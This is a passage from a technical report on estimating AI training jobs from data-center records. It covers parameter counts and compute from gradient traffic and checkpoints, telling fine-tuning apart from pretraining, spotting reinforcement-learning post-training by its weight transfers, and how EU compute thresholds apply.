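To get the right answer, the analyst has to separate the two kinds of traffic and apply the formula to each. Port counters alone would not be enough for this, but flow records should be, since each GPU exchanges expert gradients with a single partner and the other gradients with a group of 64.

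Even a correct total parameter count doesn't give the number of active parameters, such as the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. The all-to-all traffic doesn't give it directly either. In NVIDIA's formula, the volume of an exchange depends on the product of the number of tokens, the number of experts chosen per token and the width of the model, and many combinations of the three produce the same volume.

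### Checking the size against a checkpoint

Checkpoint size gives a second estimate of the parameter count that doesn't depend on the layout, the number of replicas or how they exchange gradients. The example job's checkpoints are 980 GB each, which means 70 billion parameters at 14 bytes per parameter, 82 billion at 12 bytes or 98 billion at 10 bytes.

In the table of gradient traffic, only the 70-billion size falls within this range. The match is good evidence that the job uses 16-bit gradients and ordinary all-reduces, or sharding with the same traffic volume, but two errors together could also produce a match. If each replica actually had 64 GPUs, the two 47-billion rows would become 93 billion, which also fits the checkpoint.

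For a mixture-of-experts model, the checkpoint is the better source because it normally contains every expert once. DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint would be about 9.4 TB at 14 bytes per parameter, which would rule out the estimate of 27 billion parameters.

### Tokens and step time

The rule of six operations per parameter per token links a dense model's training compute *C* to its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

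*C* = 6*ND*

*D* = 2.1 × 10^24 / (6 × 70 billion) = 5.0 trillion tokens

The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The Joint Research Centre compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* is the number of active parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count instead would make the estimate of its training tokens 18 times too low.

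The step time helps check the MFU. The example job completes 259,200 ten-second steps in 30 days, so 5.0 trillion tokens would mean 19.3 million tokens per step. Pipeline transfers offer another way to estimate tokens per step. Each transfer carries 134 MB, or 67 million numbers at two bytes each. That count equals the number of tokens in a micro-batch multiplied by the model's width. Sequence lengths are usually powers of two, and 8,192 tokens with a width of 8,192 fits. A combination of 4,096 tokens and a width of 16,384 also fits, but a 70-billion-parameter model that wide would have only about 20 layers, which would be unusual.

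If the analyst counts 32 forward transfers per step in each replica, the total is:

32 × 8,192 × 64 replicas = 16.8 million tokens per step

Over 30 days this comes to 4.3 trillion tokens and, with 70 billion parameters, 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Both match the job's true values. The calculation also gives an MFU of 35%, so the analyst no longer has to assume one. The method requires records detailed enough to show individual transfers, and it works only for jobs with pipeline parallelism. If the software splits each transfer among the eight GPUs of a server, the analyst has to add the parts together first.

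Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates often disagree even when developers disclose the inputs. For 23 models, the Joint Research Centre found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The Centre suggests reporting both estimates, using their geometric mean, and treating a large gap as a reason to investigate.

One of the Commission's examples would need such an investigation. The guidelines estimate that a language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 operations, based on 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilization. By the 6*ND* formula, the model would have needed 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the guidelines' list. Either the utilization was far below 50% or the GPU-hours included other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from.

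### Attempts to infer models from traffic

No published study appears to estimate a large language model's parameter count from a data center's network records. The closest work either calculates network traffic from parameter count or identifies much smaller models.

Li and colleagues' formulas predicted traffic successfully, which suggests that the relationship between model size and traffic is regular enough to estimate size from traffic. However, they knew the layout and number format, which an outside analyst would have to infer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) infers layouts and step times but does not try to estimate model size.

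Several experiments concern federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to tell convolutional from recurrent networks, two older types of model. They ran the server and all the clients on one PC, trained three classifiers on 16 traffic recordings and tested them on 23. One classifier got all 23 right, and the other two each got one wrong. However, the convolutional networks learned from images and the recurrent ones from a time series, so the classifiers may have picked up differences between the tasks.

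In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment over Wi-Fi with three different devices and more models. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over 98% when the test contained only known model types and up to 91% when it also contained unknown ones. They note that the size of an update is four bytes times the number of parameters, as in the gradient calculation, but they used traffic only to identify the model type.

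*NVBleed* (2025) tested whether a spy program sharing an NVLink connection with its target within a machine could recognize ten small deep-learning models in training, using 50 recordings of each. It did not test whether the program could recover the details of the models' layers. This approach can only recognize models from a list prepared in advance, so it is little help with a new model that a customer is still training.

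Research on deployed language models has the same limitation. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines encrypted traffic between users and cloud services. Packet sizes and timing can help an observer outside the data center identify which of several candidate models is answering, but not how many parameters it has.

Classification has also worked with measurements from inside servers, such as GPU activity, instead of network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy after training on such measurements from more than 3,000 workloads on a cluster at MIT.

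### Error ranges

The table shows how these uncertainties affect the estimates for 30 days of the example job. The low compute estimate assumes an MFU of 20%. The high estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the 8-bit peak, which is faster than 16-bit arithmetic at 60% of the 16-bit peak. The token range is based on the range of parameter counts consistent with the checkpoint.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Plausible range | True value |
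|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.1 × 10^24 operations | 1.0 to 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Parameters, from traffic alone | 70 billion | 23 to 138 billion | 70 billion |
| Parameters, from traffic and checkpoint | 70 billion | 70 to 98 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 5.0 trillion | 1.8 to 10 trillion | 4.3 trillion |

The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, but the compute range here is much wider. The analyst can narrow it by learning more about the job. If the job uses 16-bit arithmetic and its MFU is between 30% and 45%, as in most of the large runs above, the range becomes 1.6 to 2.4 × 10^24, which is within 30% of the best estimate.

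In this example, the parameter range is narrower than the compute range once the analyst has a checkpoint. The compute estimate is still more robust, because the hardware puts a firm upper limit on it. In 30 days, 2,048 H100s can't perform more than 5.25 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.05 × 10^25 in 8-bit, whatever the model's architecture or the customer's software.

The parameter count has no comparable limit. It depends on the layout, the number format and how replicas share their weights, and a wrong guess about any of these can change the estimate by a factor of 1.5 or more. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, misreading the layout can lead to an estimate of 27 billion or 1.7 trillion parameters from the same traffic. If the customer saves checkpoints where the operator has no records, the analyst may have no way to detect the mistake. A parameter estimate based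 only on traffic should come with a list of its assumptions, and an operator who has to report a single figure should report compute.

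## Separating fine-tuning from pretraining

An estimate of a model's size and training compute doesn't show whether the customer trained it from scratch or started from an existing model. Full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight, runs the same training steps as pretraining. If a customer fine-tuned the example job's model on the same 2,048 GPUs with the same settings, each GPU would still send 8.6 GB per synchronization, and each checkpoint would be 980 GB.

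In the two-server experiment described earlier, Sarbakysh and Moskvin relied on this similarity when they used two fine-tuning runs to represent large-scale training. One run trained Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps on C4, a collection of web text that developers also use for pretraining. This was a reasonable substitute because the traffic of a step doesn't depend on where the weights came from.

The differences between fine-tuning and pretraining appear over the whole job. The table compares three ways to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the example job's GPUs, at the same speed and with about four bytes of text per token.

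| Job | Tokens | Model read at the start | Text read in total | Duration | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 140 GB | 4 GB | 10 minutes | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Continued pretraining | 2 trillion | 140 GB | 8 TB | 14 days | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | None | 60 TB | 105 days | 6.3 × 10^24 |

### What the job reads

A pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so it has no model to load. A fine-tuning job has to load a finished model, usually at two bytes per parameter.

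A pretraining job also loads a model when it restarts after a failure, but it needs the full training state, which is 980 GB here. The analyst should therefore find the first job in a chain of restarts and compare its first read with the size of its later checkpoints. A read about one-seventh the size of a checkpoint, or smaller if the publisher stored the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, suggests that the job started from finished weights. A read as large as a checkpoint, from a customer with no earlier job, suggests that the run began at another provider.

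An access log can also show where the weights file came from. If one of the customer's earlier jobs wrote it, the new job is probably a later stage of the same project.

Loading a model isn't evidence of training, since inference servers do it too. It doesn't rule out pretraining either, because some developers train a small model from scratch to imitate a larger one, and the job has to load the larger model. In that case, the size of the read won't match the size of the checkpoints.

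The operator may have no record of the weights being read if they were already on the servers' own disks. If the customer downloads them from the internet, port counters on the external network should show at least 140 GB arriving, or about 9 TB if 64 replicas each download their own copy.

The amount of training text is harder to misread, because pretraining can use thousands of times more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, so the analyst should count each file once. Images and video take up more bytes per token than text, and compression reduces the number of bytes, so counting bytes gives only the order of magnitude.

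### What LoRA sends

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the form of fine-tuning that looks least like pretraining. The new weights it trains are pairs of small matrices, one pair for each original matrix it modifies, and together they are called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the modified matrix as:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

Here *W* is the frozen original matrix, γ is a constant, and *B* and *A* are the trained matrices. The largest matrices in the layers of Llama 3 70B are 8,192 by 28,672, or 235 million weights each. A rank-16 adapter for one of them has 590,000 parameters.

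The earlier attention-only example had 66 million trained parameters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns better when it covers the other matrices too, and including them brings the total to 207 million. At two bytes each, the gradients are 0.41 GB instead of 140 GB, about 340 times less. A checkpoint with the adapter's training state is 2.9 GB instead of 980 GB.

In the example job's layout, each GPU would send about 25 MB per synchronization, which takes half a millisecond. This is less than a fifth of a single pipeline transfer. The pipeline transfers would not shrink, because the backward pass must still reach the adapters in the earlier layers. An analyst would see the two-way pipeline traffic of training but no obvious synchronization burst, and might conclude that the customer was training 64 separate models.

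Most LoRA jobs don't need such a layout. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more. A 70-billion-parameter model and its adapter fit on one H100 server, so the network between servers may carry no training traffic.

LoRA's saving in network traffic can largely disappear if the software shards the frozen weights across servers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) says LoRA can reduce communication under ZeRO and FSDP, but with full sharding this applies only to the gradients. The GPUs still have to gather the frozen weights twice per step. In *FCDP*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured LoRA training on two servers with 16 GPUs. Standard full sharding sent 213.7 GB between the servers in each step, compared with 0.16 GB when each server kept its own copy of the frozen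 weights.

Sufficiently detailed records can still distinguish fully sharded LoRA from full fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass sends about twice as much data as the forward pass, because it exchanges gradients as well as gathering weights. In the LoRA measurements, the two passes sent similar amounts, 110 GB forward and 103 GB backward.

LoRA is a poor way to hide pretraining. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* repeats a rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least one parameter for each training token the model must learn to produce. By that rule, the rank-16 adapter suits about 200 million tokens, and an adapter for a trillion tokens would be larger than the model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA keeps learning beyond its capacity, but less efficiently. Reinforcement learning is an exception, since even rank 1 matched full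 fine-tuning in their tests.

### Sizes of real runs

The shortest runs here come from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system can train a model to a set quality level. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's Llama 2 70B test is LoRA fine-tuning and its Llama 3.1 8B test is pretraining from random weights. The run times come from Wccftech and Nebius.

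| Run | Kind of training | GPUs | Duration | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, MLPerf | LoRA fine-tuning | 8 | 8 minutes | 6 × 10^18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLPerf | Pretraining | 8 | 72 minutes | 6 × 10^19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training | 2,048 | 2.4 hours | 6 × 10^21 |
| 70-billion-parameter models on SAKURAONE | Continued pretraining | 136–256 | Up to 7 weeks | Up to 4 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 2,048 | 54 days | 3.3 × 10^24 |
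| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Pretraining | 4,096 | 90 days | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Not published | Not published | At least 9 × 10^24 |

The operation counts for MLPerf and SAKURAONE assume that the GPUs ran at 34% of their peak rate (8-bit for MLPerf, 16-bit for SAKURAONE). The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, about 0.2% of the GPU-hours for pretraining. Post-training would take 2.4 hours if it used the whole cluster.

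The figure for Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the least certain. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K2.5 presumably took at least as much. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that the base accounted for a quarter of the final model's compute. By that estimate, Cursor's own training would have taken three times as much as the base, or at least 9 × 10^24 operations, but the company doesn't say how much of that was continued pretraining.

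So training that starts from an existing model can be larger than most pretraining runs, and a pretraining run can be as small as a fine-tuning job. The number of GPUs doesn't reliably distinguish them either. NVIDIA also ran the LoRA benchmark on 512 GPUs, where it took 24 seconds. At the other extreme, *Towards Training Private LLMs* describes fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on four Mac Studio desktop computers at 936 tokens a second. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take about 30 hours.

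### Hosted fine-tuning services

A company can fine-tune a model without renting GPUs. *ALTO* (2026) lists Azure OpenAI, AWS SageMaker and Google Vertex AI as services that offer LoRA fine-tuning through an API. Thinking Machines sells a similar service, Tinker. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, Tinker's users control the training algorithm while its software manages the work across GPUs.

Many users' adapters can share one copy of the frozen base model in both training and inference. *ALTO* cites an inference program, LoRAX, that can serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU.

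Suppose a fine-tuning service rents the example job's 2,048 GPUs for 90 days. The GPUs could perform 5.4 × 10^24 operations in that time, and an operator that knew only the total might suspect one large pretraining run. But a rank-16 adapter trained on 200 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, so the service could have produced some 90,000 of them. (LoRA takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the software doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.)

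The storage records would show many checkpoints of a few gigabytes at unrelated times, whereas the example job would write 980 GB on all its servers at once. The size of the smaller checkpoints depends on the adapter's rank. The University of Virginia module gives Tinker's default rank as 32, which would double each checkpoint to 5.8 GB. Network records would help too, because the servers don't need to synchronize different users' adapters.

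If the operator runs the fine-tuning service itself, it should have a record of each job and wouldn't need to infer anything from traffic. If it only rents machines to the service, its records list the service as a single customer, and it would have to ask the service how the work divides among users.

### Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens

Suppose a customer downloads the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and trains it on another 2 trillion tokens, using the example job's setup. For two weeks, the gradient traffic, restarts and checkpoints would look the same as in a pretraining run. Power draw would look the same too, because the GPUs would be doing the same work.

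The job's first read was a 140 GB file from outside, which shows that the customer started from an existing model. The job's totals, 8 TB of text and the GPU-hours, show that it was about 2,000 times as large as the fine-tuning job with a billion tokens. Reporting both facts would be more useful than choosing between "fine-tuning" and "pretraining".

Sudden changes in step time or checkpoint interval during the job are less useful, because they mark a new phase but don't show whether the job started from existing weights. Cursor spent most of its continued-pretraining compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. But Upstage also moved to longer sequences when it trained Solar Open from scratch, and a run from scratch can also end with fine-tuning.

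Varying transfer sizes are a weak sign of fine-tuning on conversations or coding tasks, because these examples vary in length. Cursor used fixed-length sequences for continued pretraining, which kept the load even across GPUs. But fine-tuning software can combine short examples into full-length sequences, which removes the variation.

The customer's history can also be misleading. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, but when it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch.

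### A small pretraining run

The MLPerf test that pretrains Llama 3.1 8B uses part of the C4 dataset. One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's fine-tuning runs used the same model and dataset, so the main difference between the two jobs is whether they started from random weights.

If a customer ran the MLPerf pretraining job and a fine-tuning job on one eight-GPU server, neither would send gradients across the fabric. The scheduler would log two short jobs on that server, and each job's full checkpoints would be 112 GB. The amount of text wouldn't distinguish them either, because the MLPerf job processes only about 1.2 billion tokens, judging by its operation count.

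That leaves a single 16 GB read at the start of the fine-tuning job. The operator could easily miss it if the server already had the weights from an earlier job or if the customer packaged them with the software. Without that record, the analyst should leave open whether the job was fine-tuning or pretraining.

The uncertainty matters little in practice at this scale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the benchmark takes less than a thousandth of that.

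### The EU's boundary for modified models

The one-third threshold described earlier normally determines whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model.

Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, so a third is 2.25 × 10^24. The example job's GPUs would reach that in about 37 days. An operator that had to estimate utilization, using the narrower of the compute ranges given earlier, could only determine that they would reach it between day 28 and day 42.

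When the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's compute, the European Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The example job's GPUs would reach the higher threshold in 56 days and the lower one in 13 hours, so an operator checking a customer's claim has to know which base model the customer used.

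In July 2025 the European Commission expected that few modifications would meet the one-third criterion. If Cursor's estimate is right, it trained Composer 2 with three times the base model's training compute, which is nine times the threshold. LoRA jobs of the usual size fall far below the threshold. Even the lower substitute threshold is more than 500 times the compute used to train the rank-16 adapter described above.

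A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one counts as posing it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that compute rules rely on developers' own figures and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used fine-tuning to get around a threshold. GPU-hours from the operator could provide part of this check, but they can't establish who is legally responsible. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer, or someone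 acting for it, trains a model further, it is still the same model, however much compute the work takes.

Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes through an API, because the service keeps the weights. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. The operator's records can show which servers ran the fine-tuning, but who is responsible may depend on the contract between the service and its user.

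## Recognizing reinforcement-learning post-training

Repeated weight transfers distinguish a reinforcement-learning job from a chatbot service. GPUs that are training the model send new weights to the GPUs that generate text. An analyst who looked only at the GPUs generating text might mistake the job for a chatbot, because inference can take up most of it.

### One iteration

Suppose the customer uses the example job's 2,048 GPUs to post-train the 70-billion-parameter model, with 512 GPUs for training and 1,536 for generation. The training GPUs hold 16 replicas, and each of the 192 generating servers holds a complete copy of the model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes the cycle as rollout, training and weight update. In more detail:

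1. The generating servers answer a batch of prompts, usually several times each.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training GPUs run forward and backward passes on the scored rollouts. Many systems compare the rollouts for the same prompt and make the better ones more likely.
4. The training replicas synchronize gradients and update the weights. Each GPU sends about 8.2 GB.
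5. The job copies the new weights, 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, to every generating server.

If an iteration takes five minutes and the training GPUs are busy throughout, they can process about 125 million tokens, or 0.5 GB of text. Copying the weights to all 192 servers moves 27 TB, more than six times the 4.2 TB of gradient traffic, assuming one update per iteration.

### The same GPUs for both phases

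In the simplest design, the same GPUs alternate between generation and training. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new weights then usually stay within a server. The operator would see periods with little traffic between servers, followed by pipeline transfers and gradient synchronization on the same machines.

Weights can still cross the fabric if the two phases divide the model differently. In the example job's layout, each server holds a quarter of the model during training but needs the whole model to generate text on its own. After every update, it would have to fetch 105 GB from the three other servers in its replica and send its own 35 GB to each of them. Each server would send as much as it receives, which distinguishes this exchange from a transfer between separate groups of GPUs.

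Some newer systems have no clear boundary between generation and training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a job in which all GPUs generate at first, then some switch to training while the rest finish the longest rollouts. *TIDE* (2026) moves GPUs to training one at a time as they run out of work. *CTRL* (2026) runs both phases on the same GPUs at once. In one of its tests, training was active for 366 of the 438 seconds in each step, so an analyst would not have found long quiet periods.

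### Separate pools

Generating tokens is limited mostly by memory bandwidth, and training mostly by arithmetic, so many customers use separate pools of GPUs for the two tasks, as *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains. The pools can run in turns or at the same time.

In synchronous operation, generation and training take turns. *WAR* (2026) notes that training can't start until the last rollout is finished, so servers with short rollouts must wait. If generation and training use separate pools of GPUs, each pool is idle while the other works. Their power draw and traffic should therefore alternate, which makes it easier to see that both pools belong to the same job.

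In asynchronous operation, the generating GPUs keep working while the training GPUs learn from slightly older rollouts. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training the language model of the same name this way. The job sent new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, pausing generation only briefly, and discarded rollouts more than one update old. In such a job, both pools of GPUs look busy all the time, and the weight transfer may be the only large flow between them.

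### Shares of time and GPUs

Generation usually takes longer than training, but how much longer depends on the task. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts took over 70% of the time when training models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 16 GPUs. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites cases above 90%. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average step of 366 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model learning software engineering on 32 GPUs. Generating text took 54% of that time, training took 23%, and starting the software environments in which the model worked took 15%.

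The balance can also shift during a run. In *Libra* (2026), the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model learned, and generation gradually overtook training.

The table shows how some jobs divided their GPUs.

| Job | Training GPUs | Generating GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| RollArt, production model with hundreds of billions of parameters | About 500 | About 2,500 |
| TensorHub, test with a mock 1-trillion-parameter model | 768, which also generate | 256 |
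| SparseRL-Sync, 106 billion parameters | 64 | 64 |
| AReaL, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters | 6 | 2 |
| AReaL-DTA, same models | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows come from *AREAL-DTA* (2026), which reports each system's fastest split of eight GPUs between training and generation. AReaL-DTA made training more efficient, which left more GPUs for generation. Since a software change can reverse the ratio, it is little help in recognizing reinforcement learning.

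### The weight transfer signature

Each generating server in the example receives 140 GB every five minutes:

140 GB / 300 seconds = 0.47 GB a second

Unlike gradient synchronization, weight transfers go one way, from the training pool to the generating pool, and almost nothing except text comes back. Each transfer is the same size because the number of weights doesn't change.

The transfer can be very short, since the server's eight network cards could receive 140 GB in 0.35 seconds. Real systems are often slower. For models with about a trillion parameters, Hu and colleagues list reported times ranging from 10 seconds or less to 740 seconds. Moonshot AI's system takes about 20 seconds to update Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs.

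Even one-minute counters would show the cycle in the example, because one reading in five would average 2.3 GB a second and the other four would be close to zero. Five-minute readings would show only the steady average. Ye and colleagues report that new weights in production typically go out every few minutes to every few tens of minutes. Ordinary port counters may therefore be good enough.

The analyst should count the bytes that each server receives, because the sender can vary. In TensorHub, a generating server can copy the weights from another that already has them. In the example, the training pool might send only one 140 GB copy, which the generating servers would pass among themselves, so some of them would send as much as they received. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes another system, Laminar, that uses separate relay workers. In both systems, every generating server still has to receive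 its 140 GB.

### Weight updates in an ordinary service

An inference service also receives weights when a server starts or the company releases a new version, so a single transfer is not evidence of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning transfers weights far more often than an inference service does, though. If a service installed a new version of the 70-billion-parameter model every week, each server would receive 140 GB a week, an average of 0.23 MB a second. The reinforcement-learning job sends the same amount 2,016 times a week. A service also loads weights onto servers it adds at busy times, but those already running don't need another copy.

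An inference service normally loads its weights from storage or from another inference server, whereas in a reinforcement-learning job they come, directly or through relays, from GPUs that have just synchronized gradients. If each weight transfer to one group of GPUs follows a gradient synchronization in another, that is strong evidence that both groups belong to one reinforcement-learning job.

### Uneven rollouts and tool use

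Weight transfers occur less regularly than pretraining steps. In the ROSE measurements by Gao and colleagues, three-quarters of rollouts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase. In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout of a coding agent took more than four times as long as the median. A synchronous job has to wait for the slowest rollouts, so the load on its generating servers rises sharply after each weight transfer and then tails off.

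The RollArt production run used more than 3,000 GPUs for a week. Gao and colleagues report that the longest response in each step was five to nine times the mean length, and the longest iteration took 1.5 hours. The job was asynchronous, but its training GPUs still had to wait until enough rollouts were ready.

Some jobs don't send weights after every training step. *QwenGyre* (2026) is designed for agents whose rollouts last hours, and it may run several training steps between transfers. In *RLBoost* (2025), each generating server fetches the latest weights when it is ready, so servers can update at different times. An analyst should therefore look for repeated transfers of the same size and allow for varying intervals, because searching a Fourier transform for one strong frequency could easily miss them.

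Models learning to use tools also exchange data with ordinary servers, where they run code or browse websites. These exchanges are small, at most 2.7 MB each in the RollArt experiments. A commercial coding agent produces similar traffic.

Starting the environments may leave a clearer trace. Gao and colleagues describe training steps that each run hundreds to thousands of environments at once, in containers on ordinary servers. If the operator also schedules those containers, its log may show many of them starting together in each iteration. Systems that start each environment independently would spread the starts out.

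### Generation at another site

The two pools can also be in different data centers, possibly with different operators. The operator of the generating site would see inference and regular deliveries of weights, but no gradient synchronization. The operator of the training site would see a training job that regularly sends its weights elsewhere. *AuroraRL* (2026) contrasts this pattern with pretraining across several sites, in which the sites exchange gradients.

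The external link may carry only one copy of the weights. In a TensorHub test with two data centers, one group of generating GPUs fetched the weights from the training site and the others copied them locally. In the example, 140 GB would cross the link every five minutes, even though the remote site had 192 servers. That average of 0.47 GB a second could still stand out at the external ports, so both operators should include those ports in their records.

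Generation can even share GPUs with a customer-facing service. ROSE uses spare capacity on servers answering users' requests, often with a different model. Their load would follow the daily cycle of user demand, although they were also part of a training job. To detect the training, the analyst would have to notice that the servers kept receiving weights the service didn't need.

### Transfers that shrink

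The greatest weakness of this signature is that a job doesn't have to send all the weights. Reinforcement learning usually changes each weight very little, and the common 16-bit format, BF16, has only eight significant bits, so rounding often erases the change. Hu and colleagues found that more than 99% of the 32-bit master weights changed in each step, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit copies did.

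A job can therefore send only the changed weights and their positions. If a fraction ρ of *N* weights changes, with two bytes for each new value and four for its position, the size is:

ρ × *N* × (2 + 4) bytes

With ρ = 0.6%, this comes to 2.5 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Lossless compression can reduce the six bytes to about 3.2, and the total to 1.3 GB. The receiving server still gets exactly the same weights as after a full transfer.

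With LoRA the transfer can be smaller still, because the job only has to send the adapter. The table compares the options for the example. The last column gives the time each would take under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed limit of 1 MB a second on traffic between servers.

| What each server receives | Size | Average over five minutes | Time at 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 140 GB | 467 MB/s | 39 hours |
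| Changed weights and positions | 2.5 GB | 8.4 MB/s | 42 minutes |
| The same, compressed | 1.3 GB | 4.5 MB/s | 22 minutes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 1.4 MB/s | 7 minutes |
| Rank-1 adapter | 26 MB | 0.09 MB/s | 26 seconds |

A limit that makes ordinary pretraining impractical might thus allow reinforcement learning, as long as the training pool fits inside one server or rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limit may not work for reinforcement learning and leave the question to future work.

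Compressed updates also vary in size. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the share of changed weights fell from about 0.75% to below 0.56% within eight steps. An analyst looking for transfers of identical size would have to allow for this variation.

Customers who run generation at another site have a strong reason to use such methods. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that moving a full checkpoint of a 1-trillion-parameter model between two AWS regions through object storage took 87.5 minutes. Their system can send compressed changes through the same kind of storage, and according to Hu and colleagues, Cursor did something similar for its Composer 2 model. The network records may then show no direct connection between the two pools, but the storage log would show a new set of files in each iteration, read soon afterwards by many generating servers. Testing checkpoints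 during development can produce a similar pattern, but normally with fewer readers and less often.

### How much compute large runs use

Most developers don't publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute for post-training, but warns that this one case may not be representative. The share may be larger for Composer 2, but the Cursor executive's estimate combines reinforcement learning with continued pretraining.

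The share also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or operations. The RollArt production run took about 500,000 GPU-hours, nearly a fifth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If the training GPUs were H800s, which have the same peak 16-bit throughput as H100s, and ran at 34% utilization without waiting, they would have performed about 1.0 × 10^23 operations. Generation would add about a third, for a total of 1.4 × 10^23, or only 4% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining operations.

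The estimate of a third comes from comparing the operations each phase needs per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on it takes about six. If the job trains on every token once, generation accounts for a quarter of all operations, however many GPU-hours it uses.

Discarded rollouts raise generation's share of the operations. Some methods keep generating until they have enough useful examples. Gao and colleagues found that one ROSE job generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as its batch size. At that ratio, generation would take 11.4 operations per parameter for every six used in training, or about two-thirds of the total.

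### Whether rollouts count as training

As a general rule, the European Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, though they don't mention rollouts by name. That includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples are included too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

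Rollouts fit this description closely, so they probably count toward the threshold of 10^25 operations. It is less clear whether they count for models that don't pose systemic risk, because the guidelines then include only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that rollouts, unlike backward passes, don't contribute directly.

The guidelines exempt the training of reward models, which some jobs use for scoring, and compute used only to evaluate a model. Operators can't easily apply the second exemption, because a server answering test questions to measure progress looks the same as one generating rollouts.

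Erben and colleagues propose a clearer rule, which counts any computation that updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition, and the study lists learning through self-play as an example. Its main case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took 10^11, so leaving out generation would omit more than 99% of the compute.

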